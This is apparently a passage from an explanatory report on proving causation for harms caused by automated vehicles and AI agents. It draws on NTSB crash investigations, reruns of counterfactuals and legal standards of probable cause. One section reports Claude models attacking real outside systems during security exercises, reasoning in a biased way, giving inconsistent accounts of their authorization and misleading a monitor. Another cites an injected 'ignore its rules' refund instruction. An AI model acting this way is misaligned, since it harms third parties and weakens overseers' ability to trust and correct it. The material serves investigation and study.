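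Uber's logs recorded what the system detected from 5.6 seconds before impact, when it first registered the woman. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. When it finally identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's design delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

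With logs like these, a claimant can identify specific alternatives, such as keeping an object's path when its classification changes or removing the one-second delay. The Philadelphia record is much less useful for this because, although Ford's software tracks several objects, the BlueCruise module saves data only about the vehicle ahead in the same lane, and only for two seconds. Even with Uber's detailed logs, the NTSB found that the probable cause in Tempe was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

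The Mountain View investigation shows the value of getting the driver's phone. Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla using Autopilot, its partial driving automation, steered out of its lane and into a damaged highway barrier in California, killing the driver. The NTSB established that he had been playing a game on his phone, and could combine phone records with the car's data on speed, steering and hands on the wheel. In the Philadelphia investigation, without the driver's phone, the NTSB could say only that the driver had "likely" been distracted by a phone.

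### The open Waymo investigations

The NTSB is also investigating two incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) dates the Austin violation that followed a remote assistant's wrong answer to January 12, 2026, and a separate violation occurred on January 14. On January 12, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four human drivers passed the bus before the assistant, who was in Michigan, replied. The bus's stop arms were still out when the Waymo drove on.

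School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline. The agency calls its account preliminary and has not determined a probable cause. The assistant's answer to the car was wrong, since the bus's red lights were flashing. To learn why, investigators would need the images on the assistant's screen and when each arrived. They would also need to know what the car would have done without an answer, and whether Waymo could have designed it to stay stopped when an extended stop arm was visible to its own cameras. The assistant's answer and the car's reliance on it could both be but-for causes.

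The NTSB is examining another school bus incident, from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. On November 9, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software update in the company's December 2025 recall worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

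In the other incident, on January 23, 2026, a Waymo that had been traveling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She had left a car in a line of traffic and run into the road between that car and a large SUV. Video from the school and from the Waymo shows the Waymo braking, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not give its speed at impact or when braking began.

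Those details matter because a car at 17 mph covers about 2.5 feet every tenth of a second. If the girl became visible only half a second before impact, the Waymo had about 12 feet to detect her and stop. Investigators would then have to consider whether it should have been going more slowly past a school with stopped cars blocking its view. The Waymo was in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The NTSB listed the Austin and Santa Monica investigations as ongoing in April, and no probable cause had been reported in either by early December 2026.

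### Gaps in the federal rules

Ford voluntarily recorded most of the data that explained the BlueCruise crashes. The federal rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require cars to have one, although NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 passenger models could record such data. If a car has a recorder, the rule requires it to store data such as speed and braking, but does not cover driver assistance or automation. A car can therefore comply without recording whether a person or a computer was steering, though European rules already require more data.

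In December 2024, NHTSA increased the required recording before a crash from five seconds to 20, and the sampling rate from two samples a second to ten. The change would have given investigators a longer record of the Ford's speed in Philadelphia, but it would not have shown when the Genesis changed lanes, because the rule does not require data about other vehicles. NHTSA had also planned to consider adding data on partial automation, but dropped the plan in 2025.

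A separate NHTSA rule, Standing General Order 2021-01, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. For partial automation, a company must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, deployed an airbag or required a tow. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

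The resulting database is a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 partial automation crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35 and nine automakers had reported fewer than ten each. Differences between the systems may explain part of the gap, but so may differences in data collection. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics, whereas Ford's telematics do not transmit whether the airbags deployed. A manufacturer that collects less data can therefore look safer, and an expert who used these counts as failure rates would be comparing the manufacturers' reporting systems as much as their cars. When the NTSB (2026) announced its findings, it also noted that manufacturers often lack the information they need to comply with the order.

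The NTSB had asked for better data in 2017, after investigating a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida. It made three recommendations:

- H-17-37 asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to make the data readily available to federal investigators.
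- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and to require manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and the miles driven with automation on.

In 2020 the NTSB classified the responses to all three recommendations as unacceptable. In March 2026 it closed them as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded", though it acknowledged that the crash-reporting order had met parts of the first and third. In their replacement, H-26-3, the NTSB asks NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that new cars with partial automation record at least whether the system was available, when it engaged or blocked engagement, what alerts it gave and any faults. The NTSB gave the new recommendation an unacceptable rating from the start.

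H-26-3 is more concrete than its predecessors but leaves out some of what they included. It mentions neither investigators' access to the data nor miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Its minimum list also omits the objects the sensors detected and the system's confidence in those detections. A car could record everything on the list and still leave investigators unable to say why it had not braked, as in San Antonio.

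### Probable cause and legal cause

The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents and does not decide who is liable. Its regulations describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties." In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB can therefore name a failure without determining whether anyone breached a duty or sold a defective product, and it can list contributing factors without applying the but-for test to each.

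In San Antonio, the NTSB named the distracted driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. A court would not have to follow that ranking. Under California's test, for example, a defect and the driver's conduct could both be substantial factors. But the claimant would first have to prove a defect. The NTSB concluded that the circumstances were probably beyond what the car's collision avoidance systems could handle. This finding might help Ford argue that the system worked as well as could be expected, or help a claimant argue that Ford should not have allowed hands-free driving at that speed.

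Neither side can put those conclusions before a jury. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of an NTSB report about an accident may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil lawsuit for damages arising from a matter mentioned in the report. The bar covers the findings and recommendations as well as the probable cause.

Under the agency's regulations, the statute bars the Board's own report from evidence but not the factual reports its investigators write. Those factual reports must still satisfy the ordinary rules of evidence. NTSB employees can testify about the facts they found but cannot give opinions on the cause. For the BlueCruise crashes, the public dockets include factual reports on the automation and the data from the Philadelphia module. A claimant's expert can use these to work out independently where the Genesis was and how late the Ford detected the Elantra. Repeating the phone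 test would be harder because it required Ford's equipment, which the claimant would have to request access to in discovery.

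## Re-running the system to test what caused its action

Once investigators know what a system received and did, an expert can run it again with one thing changed and see whether the harm still happens. This experiment, which engineers call a counterfactual test, applies the but-for test to the system. Reading the log is a poor substitute for running it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading the finished transcript cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it.

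### The procedure

Suppose again that an AI agent has deleted a company's order records, and that the company blames a sentence hidden in one customer's order. An expert could test this as follows:

1. Restore the recorded state, which includes the agent's instructions, settings and conversation, and a copy of the database from that moment.
2. Choose a starting point. Here it would be just after the agent read the order and before it decided what to do.
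3. Run the agent from there 200 times with nothing changed, and count the deletions. This is called resampling.
4. Replace the hidden sentence with a harmless one of the same length, and run the agent another 200 times.
5. Compare the counts. If the agent deletes the records in 60 of the unchanged runs and four of the edited ones, the sentence made deletion much more likely.

The unchanged runs are essential because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try even if nothing is changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restored 62 failed runs of simulated office work, replaced one action in each and let the same agent continue five times. They subtracted the success rate of five more runs, which repeated the agent's original action, from the success rate of the changed runs. When they restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.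 An expert who changed an action and saw that success rate, with no unchanged runs for comparison, might wrongly credit the change.

In one test case, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine AI models each proposed a corrected email. With each correction, four or five of the five runs succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email. Another model instead changed a refund one step before the email. None of its five runs succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

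The expert also has to check that the restored state is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots lacked the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the restored copies only with each other would have missed the problem, so an expert should also compare them with what the original system did next. If 1,000 unchanged runs produce no deletion, the deletion may have been rare, or something may be missing from the restored state.

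The edited situation must also be one that could have existed. If an agent's early mistake damaged a database, deleting the mistake from the conversation while leaving the database damaged makes no sense. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting the re-run before the mistake or correcting both the conversation and the database.

### Finding the point of decision

A system often decides on a harmful action in an earlier step than the one that carries it out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the third step, which issued the refund, would miss the decision made in the second.

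Resampling each step in turn can find the decision, but rerunning an early step also makes the agent repeat all its later choices, so a step that didn't matter can look like the cause. Suppose the agent decides on a refund 60% of the time. Rerunning from the order lookup avoids the refund in 40% of runs, even though the lookup did not affect the decision. Rerunning from the decision also avoids it in 40%, and rerunning from the refund command never does. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which a rerun still measurably changes the outcome, which here is the decision. Shah has validated the method only on artificial models with known causes.

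This rule locates the point where the agent became committed to its action, but the alleged defect may have arisen much earlier. If the company blames an instruction that the vendor gave the agent at the start, the expert has to change that instruction and rerun the whole task.

### When several factors matter

Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that can substitute for each other. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) simulated a car steered by a neural network along a track with obstacles. In one scene, the car crashed at obstacle 6. Obstacles 5 and 6, together with either obstacle 1 or obstacle 3, were enough to reproduce the crash. An expert who removed only one obstacle at a time would have concluded that neither 1 nor 3 mattered, because the car still crashed without either one. Removing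 both prevented the crash.

The example also shows that reproducing a failure is different from learning how to avoid it. Proving that certain conditions produce the crash does not satisfy the but-for test, because the crash might also have happened without them.

The opposite problem arises when a failure requires two mistakes, because the reductions from rerunning each step separately add up to too much. Shah tested an artificial agent that fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each step goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun. Rerunning one step while keeping the other mistake cuts the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, a reduction of 0.7. The two reductions add up to 1.4, but a probability can't fall by more than 1, and rerunning both steps reduces it by only 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, splits this 0.91 between the steps by averaging each step's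 reduction when the other mistake is kept (0.7) and when the other step is also rerun (0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21). Each step gets 0.455, close to Shah's estimates of 0.44 and 0.45.

A claimant doesn't need this division to prove causation, because each mistake is a but-for cause. It might help a court split responsibility between two vendors, although it measures each step's influence on the outcome, not how careless anyone was.

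### Replaying sensor data and simulating the scene

The simplest way to rerun a vehicle's system is to feed the recorded sensor data back into the driving software. This can show whether a different version of the software would have detected a pedestrian or commanded braking sooner. It requires the raw camera and radar data, which is far more than either Ford vehicle saved in the BlueCruise crashes.

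Recorded data can't show whether the car would have avoided the crash. Once the new version braked, the car would be farther back than in the recording, but the recorded images would still come from a car that did not slow down. The expert therefore needs a simulation in which the car's position, what its sensors detect and what other people do all depend on how the car drives.

Suppose that a car traveling at 40 mph orders braking 0.2 seconds before it hits a pedestrian, because its software waits one second to rule out a false alarm. An engineer removes the delay and replays the sensor data. The software now orders braking 1.2 seconds before the recorded impact, when the car is about 70 feet away. The replay can't show what would have happened after that. If the brakes slow the car at 1 g, it stops after about 53 feet and the pedestrian is unharmed. If a wet road limits braking to 0.7 g,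 the car reaches her path at about 11 mph, but almost 0.7 seconds later than in the actual crash. At a walking pace of 4 feet per second, she would be nearly three feet farther across the road by then and might have been clear of the car.

Each of these assumptions can be wrong. The simulated brakes and tires may grip better than the real ones, artificial camera images may be easier to interpret, and the pedestrian might have stopped when she saw the car slow down. Sorokin and colleagues found that the choice of simulator can also change the result. The expert should first run the original software in the simulation to check that it reproduces the crash and the recorded speeds and detections.

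A simulated crash that matches the real one is weak evidence by itself, because the expert may have adjusted the simulation to produce it. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models to turn written crash reports and diagrams into simulations. The reports leave out many of the speeds and distances, so a search algorithm looks for values that bring the colliding vehicles close enough together and keep events in the reported order. This works well for creating difficult test scenes for driving software. In a lawsuit, though, many combinations of speed and distance may fit the same report, and the car may have had time to stop in only some of them. The expert should test the safer design on all the combinations that the physical evidence allows, not only the first one that produces a crash.

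### Anthropic's tests of four security incidents

Agents are easier to rerun than cars because most of what they respond to is text. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Anthropic reran its own models to find out why they had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a Claude model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

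Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and an unreleased research model broke into another organization's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has not studied as closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The models could not have reached outside systems without the open connection, so no experiment was needed to show that it was a but-for cause. It was harder to explain why the models carried on despite signs that the systems were real. To investigate this, the researchers cut each transcript at a chosen action, edited the text before it and let the same model continue for one or more turns. In the longer runs, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies. An automated grader then judged whether the model still took the harmful action.

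| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Continued in about 45% of runs, with or without the change |
| Mythos 5 | Statement that the host was live on the public internet | No uploads by the original route; 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder to stay within the task's scope | 90% stopped if it came last and 40% if it came three turns earlier; none stopped without it |
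| Research model | Real company's name replaced by a made-up one | Stopped in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target was an established business | Accessed or attacked it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice from the target's system that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

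Signs that the target was real strongly affected what Mythos 5 wrote but had almost no effect on what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, these signs raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Only an unambiguous statement kept it from the real repository. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, and its actions depended on whether it had permission. The two models did similar harm for apparently different reasons, so an expert should test the model that acted, not a related one.

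Tests of the research model show that a single run can be misleading. In the original run, the model recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped, which looks like a safeguard working. But when the researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. In another test, they gave it permission to abandon the task if the environment had failed, and it gave up in every run within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline.

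None of the original instructions said which systems were in scope. A victim might argue that this omission was a but-for cause, citing the reminder that stopped 90% of runs. But the reminder's effect faded quickly, to 55% after one turn, 45% after two and 40% after three. A limit in the original instructions would have been hundreds of turns old by the time the models did harm. To test the omission directly, an expert would have to add the limit to the original instructions and rerun the whole exercise many times.

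### What a model's stated reasons can prove

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, may not accurately record why it acted. In July 2026 Anthropic relied on this text to explain the first three incidents. The models had repeatedly called the internet simulated, so the company said they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

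In one test that undermined the July account, separate copies of Mythos 5 assessed each tool result from the incident on its own. They judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1% during the incident. The model could recognize the evidence, but the preceding conversation had biased its interpretation.

Asking the model to explain itself afterward is also unreliable, because the answer depends on the question, and a lawyer could get a different answer by changing the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers told it the answer would stay private. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorized to access the real company's system. When the researchers then asked who had authorized it and whether the authorization covered a real company,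 it conceded every time that it had no permission.

A model's stated reasons can still suggest what to test. When the researchers wrote into the research model's chain of thought that the situation was real, it stopped in every run, and when they wrote that it was simulated, it never stopped. Its written reasoning could therefore affect what it did next. An expert can change the fact behind a model's stated reason for a harmful act and see whether the model still acts. Such a test supported Opus 4.7's stated reason, that it was authorized, since removing the apparent permission stopped most of the attacks. There was much less support for Mythos 5's stated reason, that the internet was simulated.

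Jurors may find a fluent chain of thought more convincing than they should. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real stakes.

### Looking for a cause in training

A claimant who alleges a design defect may need to trace the behavior to how the developer trained the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) suggested that the incidents were partly due to flawed training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the company's released models did not behave as badly. This is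 evidence of general causation, but it doesn't show that such training caused these incidents.

The September investigation found no single root cause. The researchers were most concerned about biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Milder forms appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding them.

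There was better evidence about the effect of training tasks that Anthropic had left out. These tasks rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and the company released it. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of these tasks. Its biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake and says it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

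For a design claim, this comes close to testing a reasonable alternative. But the scores come from 12 simulated scenarios and measure a general tendency. To prove specific causation, an expert would have to run the alternative model on the exercise that went wrong and see how often it still caused the harm.

### How far to trust these reruns

The most serious weakness of the edited transcripts is that they begin partway through the task. By then the model had often been doing questionable things for many turns, and it may have continued partly because it had already been doing them, as the fading reminders suggest. A court therefore can't infer from a high rate of harm at a late starting point how likely the harm was when the task began.

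Starting from the beginning requires simulating everything the agent might encounter, and the agent may notice that it is in a simulation. Anthropic built such a simulation of the security exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. But in every harmful run the model had correctly described the situation as at least partly fake, so the runs can't show how often it would have done the same harm if it had believed everything was real. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke misbehavior, which probably raised all three rates.

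Invented tool replies cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a real server might have returned an error that stopped the agent. Recorded replies are better where they exist.

Automated graders can be wrong too, and the researchers could not check every judgment by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than the rates themselves. If a grader misses a fifth of the harmful acts in both conditions, true rates of 50% and 10% are measured as 40% and 8%, and the first is still five times the second. The comparison fails if the edit affects the grader, for example by making an act look authorized. Parties can guard against this by having people grade a random sample without knowing which runs were edited.

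Anthropic was also investigating its own products. It has agreed to give METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders would need access to the same model to repeat the resampling.

### Automated searches for the decisive step

An agent's log can contain thousands of actions, and several agents may have shared the work. Rerunning every step would be expensive, so an expert may ask another AI model to pick out the step that mattered. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of this ability. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, the model must name the agent and step responsible for the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction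 would have turned the failure into a success. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and only 14.2% for the step. Even the three experts who wrote the answer key were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, after about 84 hours of work.

Later results are better but still modest, and they come from different sets of failures. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of the 1,140 long runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026). In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found it in 45% of runs, and newer models still missed it about half the time.

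Better logs help considerably. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on 220 failures and found that, with complete records, it identified the step that caused the failure 30% of the time. Accuracy fell to 17% without records of what each agent had received and how the system was set up. Letting the method rerun the system raised accuracy only to 33%. A party that kept only its agents' outputs has therefore lost much of what an investigator would need.

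Some much higher scores are misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests, because of how people had labeled them. On failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 test, avoids human labels by inserting an error into a run, but the inserted errors are easy to recognize from their wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple word-based classifier found the error in all 311 runs of one system by looking at each step separately, without working out how the error had led to the failure.

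Many failures also have no single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed customer service runs and could confirm in only 66 that a particular step made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. A claimant harmed by such an omission would have to show what would have made the agent continue.

Researchers also disagree about which step to blame when several could be responsible. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second, fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive step is the invention because it came first. Chen and colleagues would pick the failed check, since the system could still have recovered until then. A court doesn't have to choose, because both can be but-for causes, but an expert who reports a single decisive step should say which rule they used to identify it.

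*ReplayRCA* avoids the labeling problem by scoring each diagnosis on whether the proposed correction works. Grok 4.7 did best of 13 models, and its corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the unchanged runs. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably, though. When Canale and Soulis asked one model to diagnose the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. A model with a good average score can therefore still be wrong about the one incident in a lawsuit. Even a correction that works does not prove that the original action was a mistake, because a well-chosen replacement can make the run succeed despite an earlier error.

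## Moving from rates of failure to the cause of one event

Repeated runs measure how often a system does harm under given conditions, but a court has to decide what caused one particular harm. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the difference with a headache. In a large trial, 30% of the people who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12% of those who did not. Ann can use those figures to decide whether to take aspirin. If she has already taken it and recovered, the trial is less useful for deciding whether the aspirin was the cause, because she may be one of the people who would have recovered anyway.

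### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the probability that a harm which occurred would not have occurred without the factor in question. An expert usually can't calculate it exactly from repeated runs, but can calculate a minimum:

probability of causation ≥ 1 − 1/RR

Here RR, the risk ratio, is the rate of harm with the alleged defect divided by the rate without it.

Suppose an expert restores the state that an AI agent was in before it deleted a company's order records. The agent deletes them in 60 of 200 runs with the defect and in 15 of 200 without it. The relative risk (RR) is 0.30 ÷ 0.075 = 4, so the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. About 15 in every 200 runs end in deletion even without the defect, so at most 15 of the 60 deletions would have happened anyway. The defect accounts for at least the other 45, or 75%.

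The true figure could be higher because the defect may also have prevented some deletions. If every run that would have gone wrong without the defect went right with it, the defect caused all 60. The counts can't show how many deletions the defect prevented, because no run can be observed both with and without it. If the defect never prevents harm, the true figure equals the minimum. That is a safe assumption for a missing confirmation step, but not for a new model version, which may handle some jobs better and others worse.

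If the agent had deleted the records in 40 of the 200 runs without the defect, RR would be 1.5 and the minimum probability that the defect caused the deletion would be only 0.33. That minimum doesn't by itself meet the civil standard of more likely than not. But it doesn't show that the probability is below 50% either, as *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns, because the true value could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

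A defendant who wants to prove that the defect probably didn't cause the harm needs a maximum for the probability that it did. Dawid and colleagues calculate this maximum by dividing the rate of safe runs without the defect by the rate of harmful runs with it. The result is below 1 only when harm is common with or without the defect. If the agent deletes the records in 180 of 200 runs with the defect and 140 of 200 without it, the maximum is 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 0.33, and the defendant should win on this evidence.

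### Assumptions behind the formula

The runs have to resemble the event, and the defect must not tend to occur alongside other causes of the harm. Someone who sees Ann take an aspirin might guess that her headache is unusually bad, which would make her a poor match for the people in the trial. Similarly, a vendor might give a new version first to customers with large, messy databases, where deletions are more likely with any version. Restoring the state of the actual job largely solves this problem, because both sets of runs then start from the same database.

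The expert also has to say what would have replaced the defect. If Ann had not taken aspirin, she might have taken paracetamol or gone to bed with a wet towel on her head. For the agent, the alternative might be the previous version or the new version with a confirmation step, and each would give a different RR. In a design claim, the expert should compare the agent with the safer design that the claimant says the developer should have used.

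If nobody saved the state of the job, data from other customers can help. Dawid and colleagues describe a method by Tian and Pearl that combines an experiment with data from ordinary use. Suppose an expert tests the old version on a random sample of all the vendor's jobs, and it deletes records in 8% of them. The vendor's logs show that 5% of all jobs ran on the old version and ended in a deletion, while 10% ran on the new version and ended in one. The 8% includes the 5% that ran on the old version, so at most 3% of all jobs ended in a deletion on the new version and would also have done so on the old one. The new version therefore caused at least seven of its ten percentage points of deletions, and the probability of causation for a typical deletion on that version is at least 70%. This holds even if customers with riskier jobs tended to choose the new version.

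Chance affects the counts too. With 60 and 15 deletions in 200 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for RR runs from about 2.35 to 6.8, and at the low end the minimum probability of causation is about 0.57. Ten times as many runs with the same rates would raise that to 0.70. The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true value. An expert shouldn't tell jurors that the true RR has a 95% chance of lying in this interval, which the federal *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* calls a misconception in a passage quoted in Tortini's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* (2026). The interval also accounts only for random error, not for errors such as testing the wrong model version.

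### When the harm doesn't happen again

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. A defendant who runs the system 1,000 times and sees no failure may argue that the fault doesn't exist, but would probably have seen none even if it did. An expert would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

A rare fault can still be the probable cause of a harm, because the formula depends on the ratio of the two rates. If the agent deletes the records once in 10,000 runs with the defect and once in 100,000 without it, RR is 10 and the minimum probability of causation is 0.9. Such low rates are hard to measure, however. A test with 100,000 runs of each kind would be expected to produce about ten deletions with the defect and one without it, and at the low end of the 95% interval the minimum would be only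 about 0.2. A million runs of each kind would raise that figure to about 0.8. At ten cents a run, the larger test would cost $200,000, which may be reasonable in a large commercial dispute but not in a small one.

### Doubling of risk in court

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) notes that when RR is above 2, the probability of causation is above 0.5, so a civil court might find causation "on the balance of probabilities". Some US courts reason this way in toxic substance cases. In *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, Gold, Green and Sanders (2016) consider this a reasonable first step but point out that it relies on assumptions courts rarely state.

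In *Estate of George v. Vermont League of Cities and Towns* (2010), the estate of a firefighter who died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after 36 years on the job sought workers' compensation. The trial court used a relative risk of 2.0 as a benchmark and found that only two of the experts' eight studies exceeded it. An analysis combining the studies found a relative risk of 1.51. The Vermont Supreme Court upheld the rejection of the claim. In dissent, the chief justice argued that the firefighter's risk could have been higher than the average in the studies, given his long exposure, his lack of protective equipment and the absence of other known risk factors.

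The majority was right that an RR of 1.51 doesn't prove causation by itself, but the dissent had a good point about averages. Gold and colleagues note that an average RR of 1.5 could consist of a fivefold risk for 10% of people and a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. A new version of an agent might likewise cause slightly more deletions for most customers and five times as many for those with very large databases. Running the new version on the claimant's own job avoids relying on an average, which epidemiologists can't do.

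RR also understates how often a substance causes a disease if it brings the disease on early in people who would eventually have developed it anyway. Suppose that both versions of an agent would delete the records within a month, but the defective one usually does so on the first day. Month-long runs would give an RR of 1, as if the defect made no difference. The expert should count only deletions that happen no later in the run than the real one did.

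A strict threshold produces odd results when many people sue over the same defect. At a relative risk of 3, every claimant wins, although as many as a third of the losses would have happened anyway. At 1.8, every claimant loses, although the defect caused at least 44% of the losses.

### Whether statistics can prove what happened in one case

Even a high relative risk (RR) is calculated from other events, and some judges want evidence about the event before them. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports that US decisions are divided over whether an RR above 2.0 is required. In the Australian case *Seltsam*, the court said that a judge must actually be persuaded and should not apply probabilities mechanically. A judge who follows that approach could reject a claim with an RR of 2.5 or accept one with an RR of 1.8.

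This objection is weaker for reruns of software than for studies of populations. Studies of firefighters are mostly about other people, but an expert can rerun the same agent on the same job, with the same files and instructions. If the restored state is complete, the main remaining source of variation is the random draws. Facts about the event still outweigh the rates. If the log shows that the agent never opened the order containing a hidden instruction, that instruction did not cause the deletion, however large the RR is.

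### Rerunning with the same random draws

If the operator recorded the random draws, an expert can hold them fixed while changing the input. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one way to do this. The software adds a random number to each token's score and chooses the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token has the same chance of being chosen as in ordinary sampling. The expert then changes the prompt, calculates the new scores and adds the same random numbers.

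Suppose an agent chooses between "delete" and "keep". Their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 if the agent's input contains a hidden sentence, and 0.3 and 0.7 if it doesn't. Each option's score is the logarithm of its probability. The table shows two possible pairs of random numbers.

| Random numbers (delete, keep) | Hidden sentence | Total for "delete" | Total for "keep" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
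| 0.2, 0.1 | Present | −0.31 | −0.82 | Delete |
| 0.2, 0.1 | Removed | −1.00 | −0.26 | Keep |
| 1.5, 0.1 | Present | 0.99 | −0.82 | Delete |
| 1.5, 0.1 | Removed | 0.30 | −0.26 | Delete |

With the first pair, the sentence was a but-for cause of the deletion, whereas with the second, the agent would have deleted the records anyway. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so only the recorded draws can be used to tell the two cases apart.

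If nobody recorded the draws, an expert can use the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), which infers random numbers that would have produced the observed text and then reuses them with the changed model or input. In this example, half of the pairs that lead to a deletion with the sentence also lead to one without it, so the probability of causation is 0.5. This equals 1 − 1/RR, as it always does when there are only two options and the factor makes harm more likely. The method switches to a different token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original one, so it assumes that the sentence never prevented a deletion.

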